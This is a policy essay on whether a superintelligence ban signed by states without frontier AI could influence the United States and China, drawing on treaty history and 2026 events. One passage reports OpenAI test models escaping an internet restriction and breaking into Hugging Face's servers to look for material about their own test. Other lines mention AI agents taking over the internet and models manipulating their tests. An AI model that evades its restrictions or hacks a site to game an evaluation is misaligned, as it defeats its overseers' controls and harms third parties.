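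Some of the largest investors in OpenAI and Anthropic come from countries that might join a ban. The Japanese company SoftBank had put more than $30 billion into OpenAI by the end of 2025. Singapore's sovereign fund GIC helped to lead a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February 2026, and MGX of Abu Dhabi has invested in both companies. If Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates prohibited such investments, OpenAI and Anthropic would lose backers that few others could match in size. However, these three governments may be among the least likely to do so, because they have been buying a place in the American AI industry and would have to give it up.

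Demand for the debt has also been very strong. When Meta sold $30 billion of bonds, investors placed orders for about $125 billion, so Meta could have lost more than three quarters of those orders and still sold all the bonds, though perhaps at a higher interest rate.

AI companies would be much more exposed to a financing ban in a downturn. If AI profits disappointed and lenders were already nervous, a company that had to replace old debt might find few buyers for its new debt, and the loss of Dutch or Japanese pension funds could decide whether a data centre went ahead. A ban would work best by adding pressure to an industry already in trouble. It would probably hit OpenAI, Anthropic and Oracle first and do least to Alphabet and Microsoft, which have income from other businesses, so Alphabet's Google DeepMind might end up with fewer rivals.

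### What foreign buyers did to modified wheat

Genetically modified crops are a good test of the second channel, because the technology was valuable, American companies led it, and many other countries disliked it. In January 2000 governments adopted the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which regulates trade in modified crops but does not ban them. An exporter must get the importing country's consent before first sending seeds or other living modified organisms for release into the environment, and the country may refuse when the science is uncertain. The procedure is lighter for grain used as food or animal feed. More than 170 parties have joined, including China and the European Union.

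The United States is not a party to the protocol because it never ratified the parent treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, and only parties to that treaty can join. American exporters still have to follow the protocol's rules when they sell to countries that apply them, whether or not American officials feel ashamed of staying out.

Monsanto had developed a spring wheat that survived its weedkiller Roundup, so farmers could spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The United States exported about half of its wheat, and millers in Japan and Europe said they would not buy the modified kind. The two kinds would have been hard to keep apart, because grain from many farms mixes in elevators, trains and ships. Buyers might have stopped buying American spring wheat altogether, and farmers who did not want the new seed could have lost sales because their neighbours planted it. Many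 farmers asked Monsanto to wait, and in May 2004 it shelved the product.

Monsanto gave commercial reasons for the decision, much as Textron did later. It said that spring wheat was less attractive than its other projects and that farmers were planting less of it. Both claims were true, and wheat was a small part of its research. But objections from abroad had shrunk the market further before Monsanto had sold any seed. Customers can apparently stop a product before it goes on sale, which is encouraging for a preventive ban.

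They did not stop the technology. About 85% of American soybeans were already genetically modified in 2004, and the share has risen since. Most soybeans become animal feed and oil, so shoppers seldom see them, and Europe's livestock farmers kept importing them. Modified wheat later came back. Argentina approved a drought-tolerant variety in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its main customer, agree to import it, which Brazil did a year later. American regulators cleared the same wheat for planting in 2024.

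The protocol probably contributed little to Monsanto's retreat. It had been in force for only eight months, and European governments had stopped approving new modified crops in 1998, before it existed. Millers were afraid of what their customers would think. A treaty can help by giving importing countries a common procedure and some legal cover, but only if someone wants to refuse the imports.

### What foreign buyers could refuse from an AI company

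AI companies sell a great deal abroad. Alphabet's revenue was roughly $400 billion in 2025, about half of it from outside the United States, and Microsoft's share is similar. Anthropic said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, though many of those users pay nothing.

How much of this is at stake depends on what the buyers refuse to buy. The table uses Alphabet's sales in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, about 29% of its revenue, to represent a large coalition, on the assumption that cloud sales have the same regional split as the rest of the business.

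| What the buyers refuse | What Alphabet loses | What the buyers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent products | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| All its cloud and AI services for business | About $17 billion, or 4% of revenue | Useful tools and the cost of moving to another supplier |
| Everything it sells | About $115 billion, or 29% of revenue | Search, YouTube, maps and most of their advertising |

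The amount in the last row is more than Alphabet spent on capital projects in 2025, so the company would certainly take a threat of that size seriously. But no electorate is likely to give up Google for a treaty. The middle row is more plausible, particularly if governments start with their own purchases, which they can do without banning imports for anyone else. Alphabet would probably keep investing if it lost 4% of its revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic would lose a much larger share because they sell little except AI.

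Buyers give up much more by refusing AI than they did by refusing Monsanto's genetically modified wheat, so they are more likely to make exceptions. Japanese millers who refused the modified wheat could buy ordinary wheat of the same quality, and the modified kind offered them nothing because its benefits went to farmers. A European bank that refuses the best American AI model has to use a worse one, while its competitors may use the best.

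AI also has no equivalent of the grain elevator. Google can sell a permitted model to a hospital in Lyon while it trains a forbidden one in Texas, and the training doesn't affect the hospital's product. Buyers could recreate the wheat farmers' problem by refusing every product of any company that works on superintelligence. Google's advertising and cloud managers would then have a reason to complain about the research, as farmers complained about the seed. But a boycott would not affect a specialist such as Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, which was set up to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence.

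### What a foreign ban would tell investors about regulation

Fear that the US government might one day ban the work could affect investment far more than a higher interest rate. Suppose a company plans a $30 billion data centre for training frontier models. It expects the site to be worth $39 billion if the work stays legal and $12 billion if a ban ends it. The project is worth building as long as the chance of a ban is below one in three. Each additional percentage point of risk lowers the site's expected value by $270 million, which is about 200 years' worth of the extra interest that divestment would add to Meta's bonds.

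The loss would be smaller if the company could use the same chips for something legal, such as running existing models for customers. If the site were still worth $27 billion after a ban, the company would cancel the project only if the chance of a ban reached 75%.

A treaty among other countries would change these odds only if investors thought it would influence American or Chinese policy. The British government has rejected a ban, President Trump has rejected international control of AI, and a fund manager in New York would probably pay more attention to American elections than to other countries' ratifications. Researchers could test this when governments open a ban for signature by checking whether AI companies' shares fall that day and whether their borrowing costs rise compared with those of other large firms. The *Statement on Superintelligence* was only a letter, but the record orders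 for Meta's bonds the following week suggest that it did not deter lenders.

If investors came to expect a ban, some companies might speed up instead of slowing down. Because MIRI's draft would exempt existing models, a company that expected the rules to take effect in five years would have a good reason to train its largest model just before then. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by announcing early that the exemption would cover only models trained before the talks began.

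## Whether the United States and China would join later

Investors would take a foreign ban more seriously if they expected the United States or China to join it one day, but the three humanitarian bans give them little reason to expect that. The United States, Russia and China have stayed out of all three, although the mine ban has been open to new members for 29 years, the cluster munition ban for 18 and the nuclear ban for nine.

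Counting each power's years outside each treaty separately gives 168 years in which neither power joined. A common statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* tries, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. Here that puts the chance that a given power joins a given treaty at 1.8% a year at most, or about one in six over a decade. The rule assumes that the years are independent, but a government that refused last year will probably refuse this year for the same reasons, so the real uncertainty is larger.

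### Powers that joined decades late

Great powers have joined other treaties very late. American diplomats helped write the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which forbids the use of poison gas and germ weapons in war, and the United States signed it. But the Army's Chemical Warfare Service, veterans and the chemical industry lobbied against it, and in 1926 the protocol's supporters in the Senate gave up without a vote. The United States ratified it in 1975.

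Foreign disapproval played some part in this. American forces used tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and in December 1969 the UN General Assembly voted 80 to 3 that the protocol covered such chemicals. Only Australia and Portugal sided with the United States. The government also faced pressure at home, especially after thousands of sheep died near an Army nerve gas testing site in Utah in 1968. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and sent the protocol back to the Senate in 1970.

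The Geneva Protocol then stalled for four more years, because Nixon insisted that tear gas and herbicides were exempt and leading senators disagreed. In December 1974, with American troops out of Vietnam, President Ford renounced the first use of both in war, with some exceptions, and the Senate approved the protocol unanimously. A change of president had helped to start the process, but senators and the White House settled the question only when the army no longer needed the chemicals. The norm probably kept the question under discussion until then.

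The United States also gave up less than it seems. It reserved the right to retaliate with gas, and the protocol does not ban making it. In 1987, twelve years after ratifying, the United States began producing new chemical weapons.

France and China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1992, 24 years after it opened for signature. The NPT allows nuclear weapons to states that had exploded one before 1967. Both countries had, so they could join without giving up any warheads. France had promised in 1968 to behave as if it were a member, while China had denounced the treaty as a way to protect the superpowers' nuclear monopoly.

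Changed interests explain why France and China decided to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 better than new governments do. François Mitterrand had been the French president for ten years when he announced in June that France would join, and China's leadership had changed little since it sent troops into Tiananmen Square in 1989. But the Cold War was over, and inspectors had just discovered how far Iraq had got with a secret nuclear bomb programme. China also wanted to end the isolation that followed Tiananmen. Once France had decided, China would have been the only one of the five recognized nuclear powers outside the treaty, and it announced two months later that it would join too.

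That last motive looks like fear of stigma, or at least a wish for respectability. But joining had little immediate effect on China's weapons. In May 1992, two months after joining, China carried out its largest underground nuclear test. Membership had more effect on exports. After American officials discovered that a Chinese company had sold Pakistan parts for uranium centrifuges, China promised in 1996 to stop helping nuclear facilities that were closed to inspectors.

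China has also joined a treaty late to look better than the United States. It abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, and it joined in July 2020, a little over a year after President Trump renounced the American signature. Under the treaty, each government judges its own arms exports, so China could present itself as the responsible power while giving up very little.

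In all these cases the late joiner kept what it valued most. France and China even gained by joining, because the NPT recognized their right to nuclear weapons and denied it to others. A superintelligence ban would require the two leading developers to give up their lead. Great powers had also founded or joined the Geneva Protocol and the NPT early, so a government that stayed out was rejecting rules that other great powers had accepted. The United States would not be in that position if it stayed out of a ban signed by Norway, Kenya and Peru, because China would not have signed either.

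### Strict rules first, or great powers first

Governments that want the great powers to eventually join can either write demanding rules and accept that few states will join at first, or write modest rules that the great powers can accept and tighten them later.

In a 1998 paper, the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom favoured starting with a small group of keen states, which can agree on deep commitments and then admit others as they become ready. A large founding group has to satisfy its most reluctant members. The European Community grew this way. Britain refused to take part in the 1950s, applied in 1961 and joined only in 1973, largely on terms that the six founders had already settled. But the founders included France, West Germany and Italy, and Britain wanted access to their markets. A group of states without frontier AI would have less to attract the United States.

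The first ozone treaty, the Vienna Convention of 1985, required only research and the exchange of information, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years later. The history of nuclear testing is less encouraging. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The agreement relieved public fears of fallout, and the Americans and Soviets then carried out more tests underground than they ever had before. Governments took another 33 years to write a complete ban, which is still not in force.

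Even so, the partial test ban eventually affected France and China, which had rejected it and kept testing in the atmosphere. Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973, and France stopped its atmospheric tests the following year. China held its last one in 1980. The French case is one of the better examples of smaller states helping to change a nuclear power's conduct. But the superpowers already observed the norm against atmospheric testing, and France could test underground instead.

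Most of the AI proposals that gained attention in 2026 would start with the great powers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described several levels of agreement with China, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the most feasible. He thought testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself harder still. He compared such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers and left each side with a deterrent.

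Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two governments negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would agree in advance on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research or models making more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their tests. If the signs appeared faster than safeguards improved, both sides would slow or pause specified work. She accepts that verification would be imperfect, but wants detection to be likely enough, and the consequences serious enough, to deter both sides from cheating. The scheme depends on both governments interpreting the signs in the same way, which would be difficult for a sign as vague as a model's attempts to manipulate a test.

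A weak rule that covers the United States and China can limit AI training more than a strict rule that leaves them out. All other states together have about 18% of the world's AI computing power, so a rule that cut American and Chinese training by 22% would remove roughly as much as a complete ban everywhere else. But the two countries could meet a modest target by dropping their least useful work and keeping their largest training runs, so a weak rule would have to apply to those runs in particular.

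### Ways to let the developers in

The founders of a non-developer treaty could still write it to make joining easier for the United States and China. Latin American governments did something similar in the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which keeps nuclear weapons out of their region. The nuclear powers could not be members, so the drafters wrote a separate protocol for them. Those that sign it promise to respect the zone and not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. All five recognized nuclear powers had ratified the protocol by 1979, including China in 1974, when it was still denouncing the NPT.

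The nuclear powers gave up little by making the promise. Southeast Asian governments asked them for more in their own 1995 treaty, which extends the nuclear-free zone to waters that foreign navies regularly cross. Thirty years later, none of the five nuclear powers had signed the treaty's protocol, although China had offered to.

A superintelligence treaty could have a similar protocol for developer states. They might promise to warn members of serious AI incidents, not to carry out banned training on members' territory, and not to punish countries for joining. The first promise might be acceptable to the United States and China, because they agreed in September 2026 to warn each other about such incidents. An American president could sign the protocol and take credit for it without stopping any project, which would make it easier to sign but also limit its value.

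The nuclear ban goes further and lets a nuclear-armed state become a full member before it disarms. The state must take its weapons out of operation immediately and agree to a binding timetable for destroying them under inspection. In 2022 the members set a ten-year limit, with a possible extension. A state can also disarm first, as South Africa did before it joined the NPT in 1991. No nuclear-armed state has shown interest in these terms, so generous conditions do not help much when a government rejects the goal.

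The terms of a superintelligence ban could be easier for the United States and China to accept than those of the landmine ban, because neither country has a superintelligence to destroy. Each would have to stop a programme but could keep its present models. Fear of stopping alone would hold them back. The treaty could address this by letting either country ratify on condition that its obligations begin only when the other's do. Each government could then commit without relying on the other's good faith, although it would still want inspections afterwards.

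The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has a much stricter condition: it cannot enter into force for anyone until 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them, including the United States and China, have not. With such a clause, either country could stop a superintelligence ban from taking effect for anyone. If the condition applied only to those two countries, the ban could take effect for the other members at once.

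### How long treaties take

A clause that requires particular countries to ratify a treaty can delay it indefinitely, but even treaties without such a clause take effect slowly compared with the pace of AI progress. The mine ban needed ratification by any forty states, and it took effect 15 months after the signing ceremony in December 1997. METR (November 2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the models' "time horizon" doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time.

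At that rate, the time horizon would double about four times, growing 18-fold, in the 15 months that a treaty as fast as the mine ban would need to take effect. The table applies the same calculation to other treaties.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Months from opening to entry into force | Growth in time horizon over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine ban | Any 40 states | 15 | 18-fold |
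| Cluster munition ban | Any 30 states | 20 | 47-fold |
| NPT | United States, Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | 20 | 47-fold |
| Nuclear ban | Any 50 states | 40 | 2,200-fold |
| CTBT | 44 named states | Not in force after 30 years | – |

The last column is not a forecast. Public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours, so an 18-fold increase would bring them to about three months of full-time work. A 2,200-fold increase would mean tasks that take one person thirty years, and METR could not find people to do such tasks for comparison with a model. The trend may also change. In early 2025, METR estimated that task length was doubling about every seven months, which would mean four- to five-fold growth over 15 months.

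The measure is also narrow, because it comes largely from software tasks. A model that fails half the time may not be much use for some of those tasks. Time horizons also do not measure how dangerous a model is or how close it is to superintelligence. The calculation shows only that AI could be very different by the time a treaty took effect.

The 15 months from signing to entry into force also leave out the negotiations, which began in October 1996. Including them, the landmine ban took 29 months. If the United States then took as long to join a superintelligence ban as France and China took to join the NPT, it would join in the early 2050s. Many supporters of a ban expect superintelligence decades before that.

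The fastest route to binding American and Chinese rules is probably a bilateral agreement. The mine ban allowed states to apply its main prohibition as soon as they ratified, without waiting for the fortieth ratification, but two governments acting alone can move faster still. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a hotline agreement on 20 June 1963 and an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and each took effect the day it was signed. Neither agreement required either country to give up a weapon, so a deal to limit AI training would take longer.

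### Which of the two would feel the pressure

A treaty among non-developers would probably put more pressure on the United States than on China. An American opponent of superintelligence can sue, lobby Congress or organize a protest outside a company's office, but a Chinese citizen who tried to do the same could go to prison. Williams thinks the nuclear ban presses hardest on democracies for the same reason, and Harald Müller and Carmen Wunderlich discussed this problem in *Daedalus* in 2020.

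The Austrian diplomat Alexander Kmentt disputes this criticism. The nuclear ban supports him in one respect, since it applies the same rules to every state, and Kazakhstan, a military ally of Russia, is a member. Supporters can also argue that democracies should not need protection from public debate. But the same rules do not put the same pressure on every state. If a superintelligence ban slowed American companies but not Chinese ones, American officials would have a good reason to resist it, and those who care most about safety might agree with them.

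China does care about its image abroad, though, and sometimes accepts a disadvantage to protect it. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has argued that China signed the CTBT in 1996 partly because it was concerned about its standing. The treaty seemed to make China's disadvantage permanent, because China had carried out 45 nuclear tests and the United States more than a thousand. But most of the world wanted the treaty, and China did not want to be the country that wrecked it.

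China has found an easier way to protect its image than joining the mine ban. It says it shares the treaty's humanitarian aims, and it sends observers to the members' meetings and pays for mine clearance in other countries. Since 2005 it has regularly voted for the General Assembly's annual resolution in support of the treaty, on which the United States abstains. But it has never joined, and it says it needs mines to defend its long land borders.

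Beijing could easily treat a superintelligence ban the same way. Chinese leaders already say that AI must remain under human control. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for stronger awareness of AI's risks, and governments launched the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary from China's state news agency, calls it the first intergovernmental organization for AI. The organization is meant to help developing countries build and use AI, which gives many of the ban's potential members a reason to side with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Beijing is also courting other countries with open-source AI.

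The choice of members would matter a great deal. European condemnation would probably have little effect on China, which could dismiss it as support for the United States. Criticism from Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya or Pakistan would be harder to dismiss, because China claims to speak for developing countries. But these governments would have to criticize a country that offers them free AI models and technical help, and they might prefer a resolution China could vote for to a treaty it would have to oppose.

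### What moved the two governments in 2026

Both governments changed their positions during 2026, although there was no treaty among other states to influence them. The American position changed especially often. In May, after talks with Xi, Trump said that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" against dangers including biological, nuclear and cyber ones. *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* (Salvador, 2026), an article for a pro-Trump policy institute, described this as a major step toward an agreement.

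OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in mid-July. According to Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model. It had relaxed their safety limits but barred them from the internet. The models got online anyway, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke in to look for it. Zhong compares them to students who leave an exam to search the teacher's office for the answers.

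The article appeared on the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal. It calls for AI to stay under human control but insists that countries must not refuse to develop or use it. It blames the incident partly on America's market-led approach to AI. A real accident thus made the danger easier for Chinese commentators to discuss and gave them something to use against the United States.

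In September the heads of three AI companies called for slower AI development. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had just resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about self-improving AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then called for a slower pace, writing that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI quickly agreed, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

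Amodei's plan is much milder than a ban. He argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. Anthropic also asked the American government to require tests of frontier models, with the power to block unsafe ones, and to stop sales of the best chips to China. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. The companies have an interest in rules that bind their rivals, which could also make them useful allies of a treaty that bound everyone. They would have much less reason to support one that the United States had not joined, because it would not protect them from Chinese competition.

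China at first rejected the call for a slowdown, even though its minister of state security listed six major risks of AI, including a threat to the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same dangers (The Straits Times, 2026, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*). Fear for the regime may motivate Beijing more than the opinion of foreign governments, since the party cannot risk losing control of anything that might threaten its rule.

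Trump publicly opposed new limits when Xi visited Washington that month. He wrote, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, and said that China also wanted to leave AI alone, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). Xi urged safeguards at the summit the same day, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments nevertheless agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents.

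The United States and China could not agree on what to call AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to replace it. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, according to Xinhua's *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026).

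In the American government's current language, a ban on superintelligence sounds like a ban on all AI, including chatbots and medical scanners. Opponents of a treaty could easily exploit the confusion. Its drafters would need to define the banned systems by what they can do, and might be wise to leave the word "superintelligence" out of the title.

On the day of that order, the White House also announced a voluntary safety agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Nvidia and others, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). In December the administration gave the companies until the end of the year to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The administration had recently said the Department of Justice was enough, so this was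 a considerable change. But auditors check how a company manages its risks, and these commitments don't stop anyone from building superintelligence.

The debate in China has also changed. On 16 November an article in the journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative publication. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change in policy. Chinese companies are also talking openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

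Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said there that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. China's short account of the meeting adds little, so it is unclear what the two leaders promised.

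Trump's two statements can be reconciled. He objects to rules that other countries would help write, but he is willing to bargain with China, the one country he regards as a rival. This makes him less likely to join a ban written by countries that aren't developing superintelligence, and somewhat more likely to agree to a bilateral deal.

The order of events also makes outside pressure an unlikely cause. Trump discussed guardrails with Xi in May, four months before twenty countries called for control of frontier AI. In September, the same week as that call, he rejected international control but agreed to talks with China. Accidents, alarm in the industry and each government's worries about the other can explain the talks without pressure from smaller states.

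Officials seldom admit to following smaller countries, so their silence is weak evidence that a treaty has no influence. If a treaty opened for signature, American diplomats urging allies not to sign, as they did with the nuclear ban, or Chinese officials adopting its wording in their standard phrases would be better evidence of its influence. A company citing the treaty when it postponed a training run would be stronger evidence still.

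### A first draft, or a rival?

A treaty that neither country joined could still supply ideas for an agreement between them, as proposals from a small state, Ireland, did for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that governments stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and in 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution outlining an agreement to do so. Aiken's work gave the later treaty its outline and some of its legitimacy, but the United States and the Soviet Union took it up only when it suited them. They presented a joint draft in 1967, after China had tested a bomb and both feared that West Germany might want one. Ireland was the first country to sign the treaty.

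Technical work may be even more useful than a treaty text. In 1976 Sweden persuaded the Geneva disarmament conference to set up a group of scientists to work out how to detect secret nuclear tests. They designed a worldwide network of seismic stations and tried it out several times over the next two decades, before governments were ready to ban all tests. When governments negotiated the CTBT in the 1990s, they based much of its monitoring system on this work. Countries without frontier AI could likewise develop ways to check how a data centre uses its chips, and test them on their own facilities. The United States and China would need such tools for any serious limit on AI, and each might trust a Swiss or Singaporean device more than the other's.

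Neither example involved a ban that condemned the great powers. Aiken's resolution let them keep their weapons, and the Swedish group included American and Soviet scientists. A strict superintelligence ban would condemn the United States and China from the start. If American officials spent their time persuading allies not to sign it, they would have less time for talks with China, and both governments might avoid ideas they associated with the campaign.

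A strict treaty could also lead its members to reject a useful compromise. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how fast AI improves itself, but not to stop it from doing so. Members of the ban might denounce the deal as permission to build superintelligence slowly. They could reduce this risk by stating in advance that they would support any verified agreement between the two countries as a step toward the ban, even if it fell short of their own rules.

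Salib and Goldstein argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will never accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of "throttling" to get a mutual deal. A ban modeled on the landmine treaty would give neither country that kind of leverage. But other countries would have written it, and a Chinese leader might find it easier to accept limits that appeared to come from Brazil or Indonesia than limits proposed by the United States.

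The two governments might also agree to build superintelligence together, or to let each other build it under shared safeguards, and then keep everyone else from trying. This would resemble the NPT, which India has refused to join for more than half a century because it allows only some states to have nuclear weapons. For people who think superintelligence would escape anyone's control, such a deal could be worse than no deal, because each government now hesitates partly out of fear of how the other would react, and the deal would remove that fear. Members of a ban could not prevent the deal, but they could cite their treaty in opposing it and would have a reason to coordinate their refusal to supply the projects it allowed.
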